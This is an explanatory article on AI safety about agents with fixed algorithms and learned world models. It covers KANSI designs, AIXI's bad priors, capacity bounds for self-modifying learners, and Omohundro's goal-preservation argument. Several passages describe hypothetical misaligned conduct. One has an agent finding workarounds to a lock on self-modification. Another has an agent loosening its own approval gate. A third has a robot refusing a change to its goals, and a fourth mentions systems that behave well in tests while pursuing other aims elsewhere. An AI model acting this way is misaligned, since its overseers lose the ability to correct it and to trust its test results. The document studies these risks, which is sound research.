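# Non-self-modifying agents: fixed algorithms, a changing world model, and what this guarantees

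## What a non-self-modifying agent is

A non-self-modifying agent is an artificial agent that learns about its surroundings but never changes how it draws conclusions, how it chooses actions, or what goal it pursues. Researchers who worry about the safety of advanced AI find such agents attractive because the builders can study the fixed procedures before they switch the agent on, and what they learn about those procedures should still hold a year later. It is harder to determine how much this helps them predict what the agent will do.

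The contrast with self-improving machines is old. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In the 1960s the mathematician I.J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) treats both men as forerunners of self-improving software. But Turing's notebook fits a non-self-modifying agent at least as well, since its pages fill up while its mechanism stays the same.

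### Four parts of an agent

Suppose a grower buys a controller that sets the taps and lamps in a tomato greenhouse and reads sensors on the plants. Nobody has grown this variety before, so the controller has to learn how the plants respond to water and light. Its *world model* is its learned representation of how the greenhouse works, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. Its *inference rule* is the procedure that updates the world model from new sensor readings. Its *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, such as kilograms of ripe fruit with a deduction for water and electricity, which the controller tries to make high. Its *planner* is the procedure that uses the world model to find tap and lamp settings that score well.

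Suppose the lamps stay unchanged for a day and the taps have two settings, one litre per plant or three. At first the world model gives equal probability to two possibilities, that the plants are thirsty or that they need little water. If they are thirsty, three litres should score 10 and one litre 5. If they need little, three litres will rot the roots and score 2, while one litre scores 9. The planner averages over the two possibilities, gets 7 for one litre and 6 for three, and gives one litre. By evening the leaves have wilted. On one litre, a thirsty plant wilts six evenings in ten and a plant that needs little wilts two in ten, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of "thirsty" from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. In the morning the planner averages again, gets 6 for one litre and 8 for three, and gives three litres.

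The behaviour changed because one number in the world model changed. Bayes' rule, the averaging and the scoring stayed the same. So did the *policy*, if that word means the complete mapping from everything the agent has seen and done so far to its next action, because "three litres after a wilted evening" was in that mapping from the beginning. Demski's *Understanding Trust* expresses this formally with a policy π that maps observations in a set *O* to actions in a set *A*. Anything the agent remembers counts as part of the observation, so the memory of a wilted leaf is a new input to the same function. The paper also marks off a subset *A*ₘ of *A*, the self-modifying actions, which would include overwriting Bayes' rule with something else but not opening a tap.

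The table below compares these parts across three kinds of system. The ordinary learner is a program that only predicts growth, and the grower controls the taps.

| Part | Ordinary learner | Non-self-modifying agent | Self-modifying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | changes | changes | changes |
| Inference rule | constant | constant | the agent may change it |
| Planner | none | constant | the agent may change it |
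| Utility function | none | constant | the agent may change it |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an idealised version of the middle column, an agent called Alexei who plays a video game from outside it. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, and he may make a move just to find out, but he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. The greenhouse controller is not entirely outside its environment, since its computer sits in the greenhouse's damp air and runs on the same electricity.

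### Self-modification and self-improvement

*Self-modification* is a change an agent makes to its own inference rule, planner or utility function, rather than to its beliefs. The controller would modify itself if it replaced Bayes' rule with a rule that gave recent days extra weight, but not if it only learned that the tomatoes need water. *Self-improvement* is self-modification that makes the agent more capable. Not all self-modification does this. If the controller deleted the deduction for electricity from its utility function, it would spend more on electricity without getting better at growing tomatoes or at anything else.

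Yampolskiy divides the terms differently, into three levels. He reserves "self-modification" for changes that bring no improvement, such as those of a computer virus that rewrites its own code to evade detection software. The next level is self-improvement in a weak sense, which includes tuning a program's parameters and so covers much of what the definitions above count as learning. The highest is recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself and may replace its original algorithm several times. He illustrates the difference between the last two with a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes no further gain is possible. In 2015 he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

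Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, sorts the changes by whether they happen in the hardware, in what the system has learned, in its code, or in its goals. He defines learning as acquiring knowledge without large structural changes, and notes that most people leave it out when they talk about self-improving AI. But he adds that in a neural network, learning and changing the program are similar. Such a network consists of fixed arithmetic operations and a very large number of adjustable weights, and nearly everything interesting about its behaviour depends on the weights. It may therefore be hard to separate a network's beliefs from its procedures, though this is easy for the greenhouse controller.

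### NARS, a design with a fixed core

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has spent many years building a system on roughly this plan, called NARS (non-axiomatic reasoning system). It is meant to adapt to its environment despite having too little knowledge and computing power, which is more or less how Wang defines intelligence. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) specifies which parts of the system experience can alter.

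All beliefs in NARS can change. Each statement has two numbers that summarise the evidence about it. Its frequency is *f* = *w*⁺/*w*, where *w* is the total amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the amount in favour. Its confidence is *c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *k* is a constant normally set to 1. If the system has seen four basil plants in strong light and three of them wilted, "basil wilts in strong light" has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If it then sees four more in strong light and all of them wilt, the frequency rises to 0.875 and the confidence to about 0.89. The rule for pooling old and new evidence stays the same.

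That rule belongs to a core that experience cannot change. The core also contains the grammar of the system's internal language, the other inference rules, the basic routines for managing memory and steering inference, and the "mental operators" by which the system can, for example, lower its confidence in a belief or turn its attention to a concept. These operators give NARS some control over its own thinking, but they supplement the built-in routines and don't alter them. Wang and colleagues are skeptical of designs that let a system rewrite these routines. They argue that such designs usually assume the system can be sure a rewrite will help and has enough computing power to find out, and that neither assumption holds for a system short of knowledge and resources.

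NARS fits the middle column of the table only with a qualification, because its goals can change. It derives new goals from the ones people give it, at first as means to an end, and the derived goals may gradually become independent of the originals. Wang regards this as unavoidable. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources all together might guarantee safety, but would leave the system as unintelligent as an ordinary computer. Muehlhauser agreed that an advanced system's intermediate goals would shift with experience, but thought it would tend to keep its final goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. They did not resolve the disagreement. NARS does show that a designer can fix a system's inference rules without fixing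 its goals.

### Cannot rewrite itself, or would not

A locked agent cannot rewrite itself because its hardware or permissions prevent it, as when a controller's program sits in read-only memory. An unwilling agent could rewrite itself, but its planner scores a rewrite below the other possible actions. In Demski's notation, a locked agent has no action from *A*ₘ available to it, while an unwilling agent has some but its policy never selects one.

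Turchin gives three conditions that an AI must meet before it can start improving itself. It must have a model of itself within its world model, have access to its own source code and the skill to understand and extend it, and conclude that its final goal calls for self-improvement. A lock removes the access but doesn't stop the AI from reaching that conclusion. The greenhouse controller has no model of itself and meets neither of the other conditions, which is a large part of why it is such an untroubling example.

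A capable AI might be unwilling to modify its own algorithms even if nobody designed it to be. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) thinks this is more likely than most people assume. He argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same well-known reasons to be wary of whatever its self-improvement produced as people have to be wary of systems more capable than themselves. If he is right, some agents will leave their own algorithms alone even when nothing prevents them from making changes. But this is a prediction about what certain agents would decide, so a builder who relies on it is relying on the agent's judgement.

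The technical term for this kind of unwillingness is *reflective stability*. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given a choice of how to construct a successor or modify its own code, it will only construct a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. (A successor is another agent or program that the first one builds to carry on its work.) The standard example is a machine whose utility function counts only paperclips. It builds only machines with the same goal, so that goal is reflectively stable even though it isn't a good one.

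An agent that would approve a copy of itself as its successor may also approve a different kind of successor. Suppose a greenhouse controller accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 6. It would accept a plan to build a successor with the same threshold, and a plan to build one that always seeks the highest possible score, because that plan's expected score is at least 6 too. The controller could therefore lose its threshold the first time it rewrites itself, even if it works as designed.

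### The KANSI proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the usual AI safety term for designs of this sort, "known-algorithm non-self-improving" (KANSI) agents. The Arbital page on them describes a scenario in which the first AI powerful enough to be pivotal consists of algorithms that people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its example is an AI that solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology by running well-structured algorithms, something like deep learning, on a cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. The AI's builders are paranoid enough to have people watching its processes, and every problem it works on, all the time.

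That description bundles four conditions, and a system can meet some of them without the others.

- The builders understand the algorithms. A *frozen model*, a neural network whose weights no longer change while it is in use, can fail here even though it never rewrites anything, because knowing how someone trained the weights is not the same as knowing what the weights now compute.
- The agent does not engage in extensive self-modification. "Extensive" leaves some room, and the one-line summary in Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* drops the word. A reply in the discussion under the KANSI article suggests where the limit lies. One can describe a network in training as "improving itself", but training of the current sort doesn't change the algorithm so far that people stop understanding what is going on.
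- People monitor the agent continuously. This is a condition on the staff. The greenhouse controller runs the same program when the grower goes on holiday, and for that fortnight it falls outside the description.
- The agent's advantage comes from somewhere other than self-improvement, for instance from a very large amount of computing power.

The last condition explains how such an agent could be powerful, and has little to do with safety. Turchin counts added computing power as the simplest form of self-improvement, but Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory as recursive improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself. On either view, adding processors does not change the agent's inference rule or its planner.

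According to Arbital, this package would make huge classes of problems "much simpler", including reflective stability, ontology identification and limiting potentially dangerous capabilities. Ontology identification means finding the things in an agent's world model that its goal is supposed to be about. (An ontology is the set of basic things and properties in which a world model is expressed.) The article doesn't argue for the claim at length, but the reasoning is not hard to reconstruct. If the agent never rewrites itself, nobody has to show that its goal would survive a rewrite. If the builders know the format of the world model and the format doesn't change, they know roughly where to look for "ripe tomato". And if people can follow what the agent is computing, they have a chance of noticing a capability they never meant it to have. Only the first of these benefits depends mainly on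 the absence of self-modification. The other two depend at least as much on understanding and monitoring the agent, so fixed algorithms that nobody understands would provide much less of the benefit. One commenter on the article doubts that the category marks a meaningful distinction.

The article also warns about the locked agent whose planner would score a rewrite highly if it could get one. Intending to build a non-self-improving AI out of known algorithms does not ensure that it stays non-self-improving. People can't edit their own brains, yet they invented calculators to do arithmetic in a way their brains don't. An agent with a wide gap between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think might find similar workarounds. Constant supervision would perhaps catch most of them but miss a few. Keeping the agent non-self-improving might therefore take further work along the lines of *corrigibility*,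 the research problem of getting an agent to accept correction from its operators without working around it. The builders of a KANSI agent would also still need to understand reflective stability well enough to keep that gap small.

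## Analysing an agent whose rules stay fixed while it learns

The greenhouse controller's policy is a single function that stays the same all season, so its builder can prove things in advance about how it will behave in August. This is true even though the controller gave one litre of water one day and three the next, and after a whole season may do things that nobody has yet seen it do.

### One function from histories to actions

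A history is the sequence *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂… of the agent's actions and the sensor reading that follows each one, up to the present. A policy maps every possible history to an action, including the many histories that never occur. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) define an agent by its policy in this sense. They remark that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning never modify their policy, even though their behaviour changes.

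Q-learning keeps a table with an entry for each pair of situation and action. The entry estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action. After each step, the program moves one entry part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the highest estimate for the situation it has reached. Suppose that for "leaves wilted" the table has 5 for one litre and 4 for three. The program gives one litre and receives a reward of only 2. With a learning rate of one half, and ignoring future reward, it lowers the entry from 5 to 3.5. This is below the 4 for three litres, so the program gives three litres the next time the leaves wilt.

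The map from situations to actions has changed, but the switch was already part of the map from histories to actions. Anyone with the starting table, the update formula and the record "wilted, one litre, reward 2" could have worked out the switch before the program ran. Programs that act partly at random fit the same description if the policy returns probabilities instead of a single action. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy this way.

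To represent real self-modification, Everitt and colleagues give each action two components: something the agent does to the world, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A non-modifying policy always names itself. If there is only one name to choose from, the model reduces to an ordinary agent that can't change its policy. At the opposite extreme, they cite the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. They also count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, because the rover then follows a different policy, and a lock on its source code would not have prevented the change.

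I think a self-rewriting program is a single function, just as a fixed agent is. If the starting program determines every later rewrite, then the starting program and the history together determine every later action. Charles Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) make the same point in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, where a learner that switches its own update rule still defines "a single map from histories to actions". I think the two kinds of agent differ in what a builder can prove about them. In a fixed agent the same procedure computes every action, so whatever the builder proves about that procedure for all histories will hold no matter what the agent learns. For a self-rewriting agent, the proof has to cover every program the agent might become.

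Suppose the last line of the controller's program replaces any tap setting above four litres with four. Then π(*h*) ≤ 4 for every history *h*, whatever probability the world model gives "thirsty" and even if the sensors are faulty. Testing could never establish this, because there are too many histories to check. Even with only two tap settings and two kinds of evening, wilted or not, each day has four possible outcomes, so a thirty-day month has 4³⁰ possible histories, more than a billion billion.

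The guarantee covers only the command to the valve, though, so a worn washer can still let through more water than the controller specified. It also doesn't cover whether the fruit will rot, because that depends on how the plants respond to water, which nobody knew when they installed the controller. To promise anything about results, the builder needs to know how good the world model will become.

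### A ceiling on total prediction error

Watering affects the plants, so it's easier to start with something the controller can predict but not influence, such as whether tomorrow will be sunny. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and we can use the same two values for the chance of a sunny day. The controller starts with a weight of 1/2 on each hypothesis and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities, so on the first morning it gives sunshine a probability of 0.5.

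Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then divides by the probability of that outcome under the average forecast. If the first day is sunny, the weight of "two days in three" rises to (1/2 × 2/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and the forecast for the second day becomes 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. A second sunny day raises the weight to 0.8 and the forecast to 0.6. If the third day is cloudy, the weight falls back to 2/3. Each sunny day doubles the odds in favour of the sunnier hypothesis and each cloudy day halves them, so after twenty sunny days and ten cloudy ones the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1.

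The usual measure of the controller's forecast error as it learns is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true probabilities μ and the forecast ξ. For a single day, it is the sum of μ × ln(μ/ξ) over the possible outcomes, measured in nats. It is zero when μ and ξ agree. If the true chance of sunshine is 2/3, the first morning's forecast of 1/2 has an error of 2/3 × ln(4/3) + 1/3 × ln(2/3), or about 0.057 nats.

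The central result about learners of this kind is a ceiling on the sum of all these daily errors. It goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1970s, and Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, uses it as the starting point for several others. If *w* is the weight that the learner gave to the true hypothesis at the start, then

expected total divergence ≤ ln(1/*w*),

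however long the learner runs. For the sky, *w* is 1/2 and the ceiling is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, about twelve times the first morning's error. If the controller begins with so many hypotheses that the true one has a weight of only 1/1000, the ceiling is 6.9 nats. At one in a million it is 13.8.

The proof uses the fact that the mixture ξ is a weighted sum of all the hypotheses, including the true distribution with weight *w*. The other terms can't be negative, so the mixture gives any sequence of observations at least *w* times its true probability, and the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is at most 1/*w*. Under Bayes' rule, the mixture's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its daily forecasts. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the expected daily divergences add up to the expected logarithm of that ratio, which is at most ln(1/*w*).

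Multiplying the daily forecasts gives the mixture's probability for the whole sequence only if the agent uses Bayes' rule every day. If the controller switched to another rule in July, the product would no longer equal that probability, and the builder would need a new proof.

A ceiling of 6.9 nats still allows many bad forecasts. Hutter derives from it that the expected number of days on which the forecast is wrong by more than ε is at most ln(1/*w*)/ε². With *w* = 1/1000 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 691 days, nearly two years' worth, and the bad days could come at any time. The limit applies to the average over possible runs, but Hutter's 2007 paper shows that very unlucky runs are rare. For the squared Hellinger distance, a closely related measure of error, the probability that the total exceeds ln(1/*w*) by more than 10 is below 1%.

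Good forecasts also lead to good decisions, at least when the decisions don't affect what is being forecast. Suppose the controller loses between 0 and 1 each day, depending on how well its vents suit the weather. Let *L* be the expected total loss of a controller that knows the true probabilities, and *D* the total divergence. Hutter proves that the learner's expected loss exceeds *L* by at most 2*D* + 2√(*LD*). If *L* is 100 and *D* is 6.9, the learner's expected loss is at most about 166. As *L* grows, the ratio between the two expected losses tends to 1.

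All of this depends on the truth being among the hypotheses. Suppose that half of all days are sunny and the controller still considers only 1/3 and 2/3. After a hundred days, the numbers of sunny and cloudy days will typically differ by about ten, so the controller will favour one false hypothesis over the other by roughly a thousand to one. Later it may favour the other just as strongly. On most days its forecast will be close to 1/3 or 2/3, with an error of about 0.059 nats, and the total error will grow for as long as the controller runs.

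The obvious remedy is to include more hypotheses. If the chance of sunshine can be any number between 0 and 1, no single value has a positive weight, but a weaker result survives. The ceiling then grows with the number of days *n*, roughly as ½ ln *n*, so going from a hundred days to ten thousand adds about 2.3 nats. Catt and colleagues describe the general trade-off. The larger the class of hypotheses, the safer the assumption that it contains the truth, and the harder the mixture is to compute. (A very large class also contains hypotheses that themselves describe agents, which causes trouble of a different kind.)

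### AIXI and what a bad prior can do

AIXI takes this trade-off to its limit. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and it is the standard idealised model of an agent that learns under fixed rules. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, meaning those whose responses to the agent's actions a computer program could simulate. It updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. Its planner calculates the expected discounted future reward of each possible action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, and takes the action with the highest value. Catt and colleagues call AIXI the gold standard for decisions in unknown environments, although no computer could run it.

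AIXI's *prior*, the set of weights it starts with, favours simple environments. An environment whose shortest program is *K* bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. For these weights, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound of *K* ln 2 on the prediction error for a sequence without randomness, or about 693 if a 1,000-bit program can generate the sequence. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the language changes the bound only by a constant.

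The choice of language can matter a great deal when the agent's actions affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with a construction they call the *dogmatic prior*. It starts with any computable policy, such as "one litre every day", and defines an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent departs from it, the environment gives zero reward forever, a state Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. It is still a legitimate universal prior because every computable environment has positive weight.

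While the agent follows the policy, both components assign the same probabilities to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight between them. The hell environment keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the weight, about 91%, however long this continues. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from the policy can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09. As long as the agent expects more than 0.1 from giving one litre a day, it will keep doing so.

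If one litre really yields 0.3 and three litres would yield 0.9, the controller loses two thirds of the possible harvest every year and never learns this. Its inference rule is working correctly, and its forecasts may be excellent. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of actions it never tries. Catt and colleagues state the corresponding theorem that, under any policy, the mixture's forecasts converge to the truth on the histories that policy produces, provided the true environment is in the class. The bound from the previous section also covers only the histories the policy produces, and a dogmatic controller satisfies the bound.

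Allowing this controller to rewrite itself wouldn't help, because its planner would use the same beliefs to evaluate a version that explores more, and would predict that this version ends up in hell.

Leike and Hutter's other construction is the *indifference prior*, for an agent that maximises reward over only its first *m* steps. Each program in the new language begins with a string of *m* bits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every sequence of actions has the same consequences when averaged over all such strings, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from taking any action.

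It is hard to dismiss these priors on the grounds that no sensible designer would choose one. Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural, but have trouble saying what a natural one would be. One possible test is whether the chosen language and some reference language can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. Somebody still has to choose the reference language, and the dogmatic prior comes close to passing anyway. With ε = 0.1, its language needs only four extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the translator in the other direction is short whenever the dogma is simple.

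Any Bayesian agent that learns by acting, not just AIXI, is vulnerable to this problem if the designer can reweight the prior arbitrarily. In a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent in any loop that gives a little reward. But if the agent can always get from any situation to any other, and it looks far enough ahead, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible performance, because no experiment can do permanent damage. A greenhouse doesn't meet that condition, because dead tomatoes can't be revived.

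Forcing the agent to explore would get it out of the dogma. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds an exploration component, and its average performance converges to the optimum in every computable environment. But it sometimes has to take actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of optimality by falling into a trap, where the best remaining policy is easy to find but has very little value. Catt and colleagues cite other researchers' result that agents meeting standards of this type are certain to die. So the builder of a fixed agent has to choose between a prior that may discourage useful experiments and an exploration rule that may force ruinous ones, and a proof that the inference rule is correct doesn't settle the choice.

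A fixed agent can still learn a great deal about how to act. Catt and colleagues propose Self-AIXI, an agent that looks only one step ahead and learns the rest from experience. It keeps a second Bayesian mixture, over policies, and uses it to predict its own future actions. Each choice slightly improves on the predicted behaviour and becomes data for the next prediction. They prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if it meets a technical condition on how it values histories it doesn't produce, and they conjecture that it does. In experiments with computable approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two. Only the weights in its two mixtures change as it learns, though an observer might think that its planner was improving.

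### When the range of possible predictors grows

The mixture bound assumes a list of hypotheses that is fixed before learning starts. Wang, Dorchen and Jin ask what happens to learning guarantees when the learner can change what it is able to express. They distinguish five kinds of modification, which differ in how they affect the set of predictors the learner could end up with.

| Kind of modification | Example | Effect on the predictors within reach |
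|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | a new update rule or learning schedule | usually none |
| Representational | new input features, a retrieval memory | adds predictors |
| Architectural | a deeper network, a new tool router | adds predictors if the new structure can express more |
| Substrate | a different type of machine or memory | none, unless it changes what the learner can compute or express |
| Metacognitive | a new rule for approving modifications | mainly filters which predictors the learner reaches |

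The guarantee is called *distribution-free PAC learnability* (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"). A family of predictors has this property if some learner, given enough examples, will with high probability choose a predictor almost as good as the best in the family. For any desired accuracy and confidence, the same number of examples must be enough whatever the source of the data.

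Whether such a number exists depends on the family's *capacity*. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Their central theorem is that a self-modifying learner keeps the guarantee if and only if all the predictors it could reach, taken together, have finite capacity. Otherwise, for any number of examples, there is a larger set of points on which every pattern of labels is possible, so the labels seen so far give no information about the rest. The predictors must be considered together because a learner that can move through infinitely many families may have unlimited capacity overall, even if each family contains only one predictor and so has a VC dimension of zero.

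Their example is a learner that classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. In the greenhouse, the number could be a rescaled temperature and the two classes "fruit sets" and "fruit drops". A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign at most *d* times, so the set of classifiers with degree at most *d* has VC dimension *d* + 1. The learner can switch from one fitting method to another, such as from gradient descent to a faster second-order method. This changes how it searches but not what it can express. It can also raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility.

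A higher degree never fits the existing records worse and often fits them better, so each increase looks like an improvement at the time. With ten records at ten different temperatures, a polynomial of degree nine can classify all of them correctly even if a coin toss decided the labels. The guarantee still holds if the designer sets a fixed cap on the degree, but otherwise the capacity can grow without limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed margin of error is about √(*K*/*m*) for capacity *K* and *m* examples. With a thousand examples, it is 0.1 at a capacity of 10, about 0.3 at 100, and 1 at 1,000. A margin of 1 guarantees nothing, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

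To keep a self-modifying learner on the right side of this boundary, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a *two-gate rule*. A modification has to pass both of these tests:

- On a separate validation sample, the new predictor's measured error must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true error, and τ is a margin that the designer chooses.
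- The new family of predictors must lie inside a larger family that the designer fixed in advance, with capacity at most *K*.

Each measured error may be off by up to ε, so a measured drop of 2ε + τ implies, with high probability, a true drop of at least τ. This also limits how many modifications can pass. If the learner starts with an error of 0.30, the best predictor in the larger family has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.02, at most ten modifications can pass. The learner can reuse the same validation sample repeatedly, provided the designer chose the larger family and the thresholds without looking at that sample.

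The rule works only if the agent can't weaken it. An agent that benefits from more capacity may also benefit from a looser gate, and a second gate to protect the first would need protecting too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge this regress and don't claim to solve it. They suggest enforcing the gate from outside, requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same cap, or making the gate immutable, in which case the safest version of their self-modifying learner has a fixed part.

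An agent with fixed code does not automatically satisfy the theorem, because Wang, Dorchen and Jin class retrieval memories as a change of representation. Imagine a controller that stores every day's readings and predicts that today will turn out like the most similar day on file. Its code never changes, but with a thousand stored days it can reproduce any pattern of a thousand outcomes. If the memory can grow without limit, so can the capacity. A program that rewrites its own fitting method every night, but keeps to polynomials of degree five, stays within the theorem's limit on capacity. The builder needs to limit the set of predictors the agent could reach, and freezing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

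This is compatible with the mixture bound, which seemed to allow AIXI a hypothesis for every computable environment, because the two guarantees differ. The mixture bound gives a finite limit on total error for each possible truth, but the limit depends on how much weight that truth had at the start, and no single limit covers all of them. It's 6.9 nats for a weight of one in a thousand and 69 nats for a weight of one in 10³⁰. The guarantee that Wang, Dorchen and Jin study requires a single number of examples that is enough for every source of data, and no such number exists for an unlimited family. A learner that fails their condition loses that worst-case guarantee but may still do well in practice. As Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out, large neural networks often perform far better than worst-case theory would predict.

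Their theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and all come from the same unchanging source. Weather records in a stable climate come fairly close to meeting this assumption, but the controller's records of its own plants don't, because Monday's watering affects Tuesday's leaves, and the controller chose that watering based on what it saw on Sunday. They say that data an agent collects by acting would need other mathematical tools, and offer their result as a baseline. The mixture bound's assumptions about data therefore suit agents in the full sense better, though the bound applies only to the actions the agent takes.

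In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue that testing and constraining behaviour is a coherent approach to safety for agents whose learning mechanisms stay fixed, but that it gives only a snapshot of a self-modifying agent. They want self-modifying agents to remain *teachable*, so that human correction can still change what an agent believes and does after it has modified itself.

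I find the contrast too favourable to fixed agents, and some of the evidence against it is in their own paper. They note that a system that can't modify itself may still behave well in tests and pursue different objectives elsewhere. They also discuss *loss of plasticity*, in which a deep neural network gradually loses its ability to learn from new experience as training continues, and accept that this happens to agents that never modify themselves. A controller built on such a network could apply the same update rule in its third summer as in its first, yet learn much less from each wilted leaf.

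## When an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goals

An agent that can rewrite itself may still keep its utility function if it judges that a change would be bad by its current standards. If every capable agent judged this way, builders would have less reason to forbid self-modification. Whether an agent judges this way depends on how it values its own future and how well its planner works.

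### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. His main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, is a chess-playing robot.

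When this robot changes its own program, the change affects every later game, unlike moving a bishop. A change that makes the robot learn faster will make it play better forever, but one that subtly alters its goal may make it do badly forever, judged by the goal it has while deciding. Suppose somebody offers to make the robot value checkers too. It expects to play 1,000 games of chess next year if it declines, and 600 games of chess and 400 of checkers if it accepts. Its present utility function counts only chess, so it compares 1,000 with 600 and declines. It gives no weight to whether its future self would be content with the mixture. A later version of the argument, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), uses the same case.

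Omohundro allows for some exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by counting the time for which the function stored in the robot has the value zero, so the robot would score best by changing the stored function. A utility function could also take up so much memory that the robot would benefit from deleting parts it never expects to use. In a conflict, a robot might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm its own interests, and show the changed function to its opponent as a deterrent, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds systems under pressure, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, or a defeated military system that prefers a partial change of goals to destruction. All these systems still use their present goals to decide, and the defeated one gives up part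 of its goal because it would otherwise lose all of it.

The argument also assumes that the system has a definite utility function to protect. Omohundro's reason is that inconsistent preferences waste resources. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploits them, provided that this doesn't take too many resources. *AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives* identifies this as a key assumption. It is open to doubt, because the theorem behind it shows that others could exploit an inconsistent system, but not that they will. A system that nobody exploits may have little to gain from making its preferences consistent, and it is unclear what such a system would preserve.

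### A first proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. He was looking for utility functions that would stop an agent from deceiving itself by tampering with its observations. He found some examples, but then had to ask whether an agent with such a function might rewrite it.

In Hibbard's model, a policy takes the history so far and returns an action and the policy that the agent will use at the next step. The value of a policy is the utility of the present history plus γ times the value of the next policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later steps. With γ = 0.9, one unit of utility at the next step is worth 0.9 now, and one unit ten steps away is worth about 0.35. The agent, π\*, always picks the action and next policy that together have the highest expected value. Hibbard proves that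 the next policy it picks is always π\* itself.

Suppose π\* handed over to another policy π′ because π′ had a strictly higher value. Then π′ must do better than π\* after at least one possible observation, so the pair π′ picks at that point must be worth more than the pair π\* would pick. But π\* by definition picks the pair that is worth most, so no such π′ exists.

The proof assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent keeps its current policy unless a rewrite would be strictly better. Hibbard defends this last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain, and the Gödel machine follows a similar rule. But as Everitt and colleagues later pointed out, the proposition therefore shows only that one optimal policy does not modify itself. Another optimal policy might choose a rewrite that is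 equally good.

The agent can still improve its predictions, even though the same reasoning would stop it from choosing to change them. Suppose the greenhouse controller gives "thirsty" a probability of 0.75. Using its present beliefs, it would expect 0.75 to be more accurate than any other probability, so it would never approve a change. Hibbard argues that agents learn better predictions from the history of their interactions, rather than choosing them by looking forward, and that this learning is already part of the model. The planner therefore never has to approve the inference rule's updates, which is why a changing world model doesn't count as self-modification.
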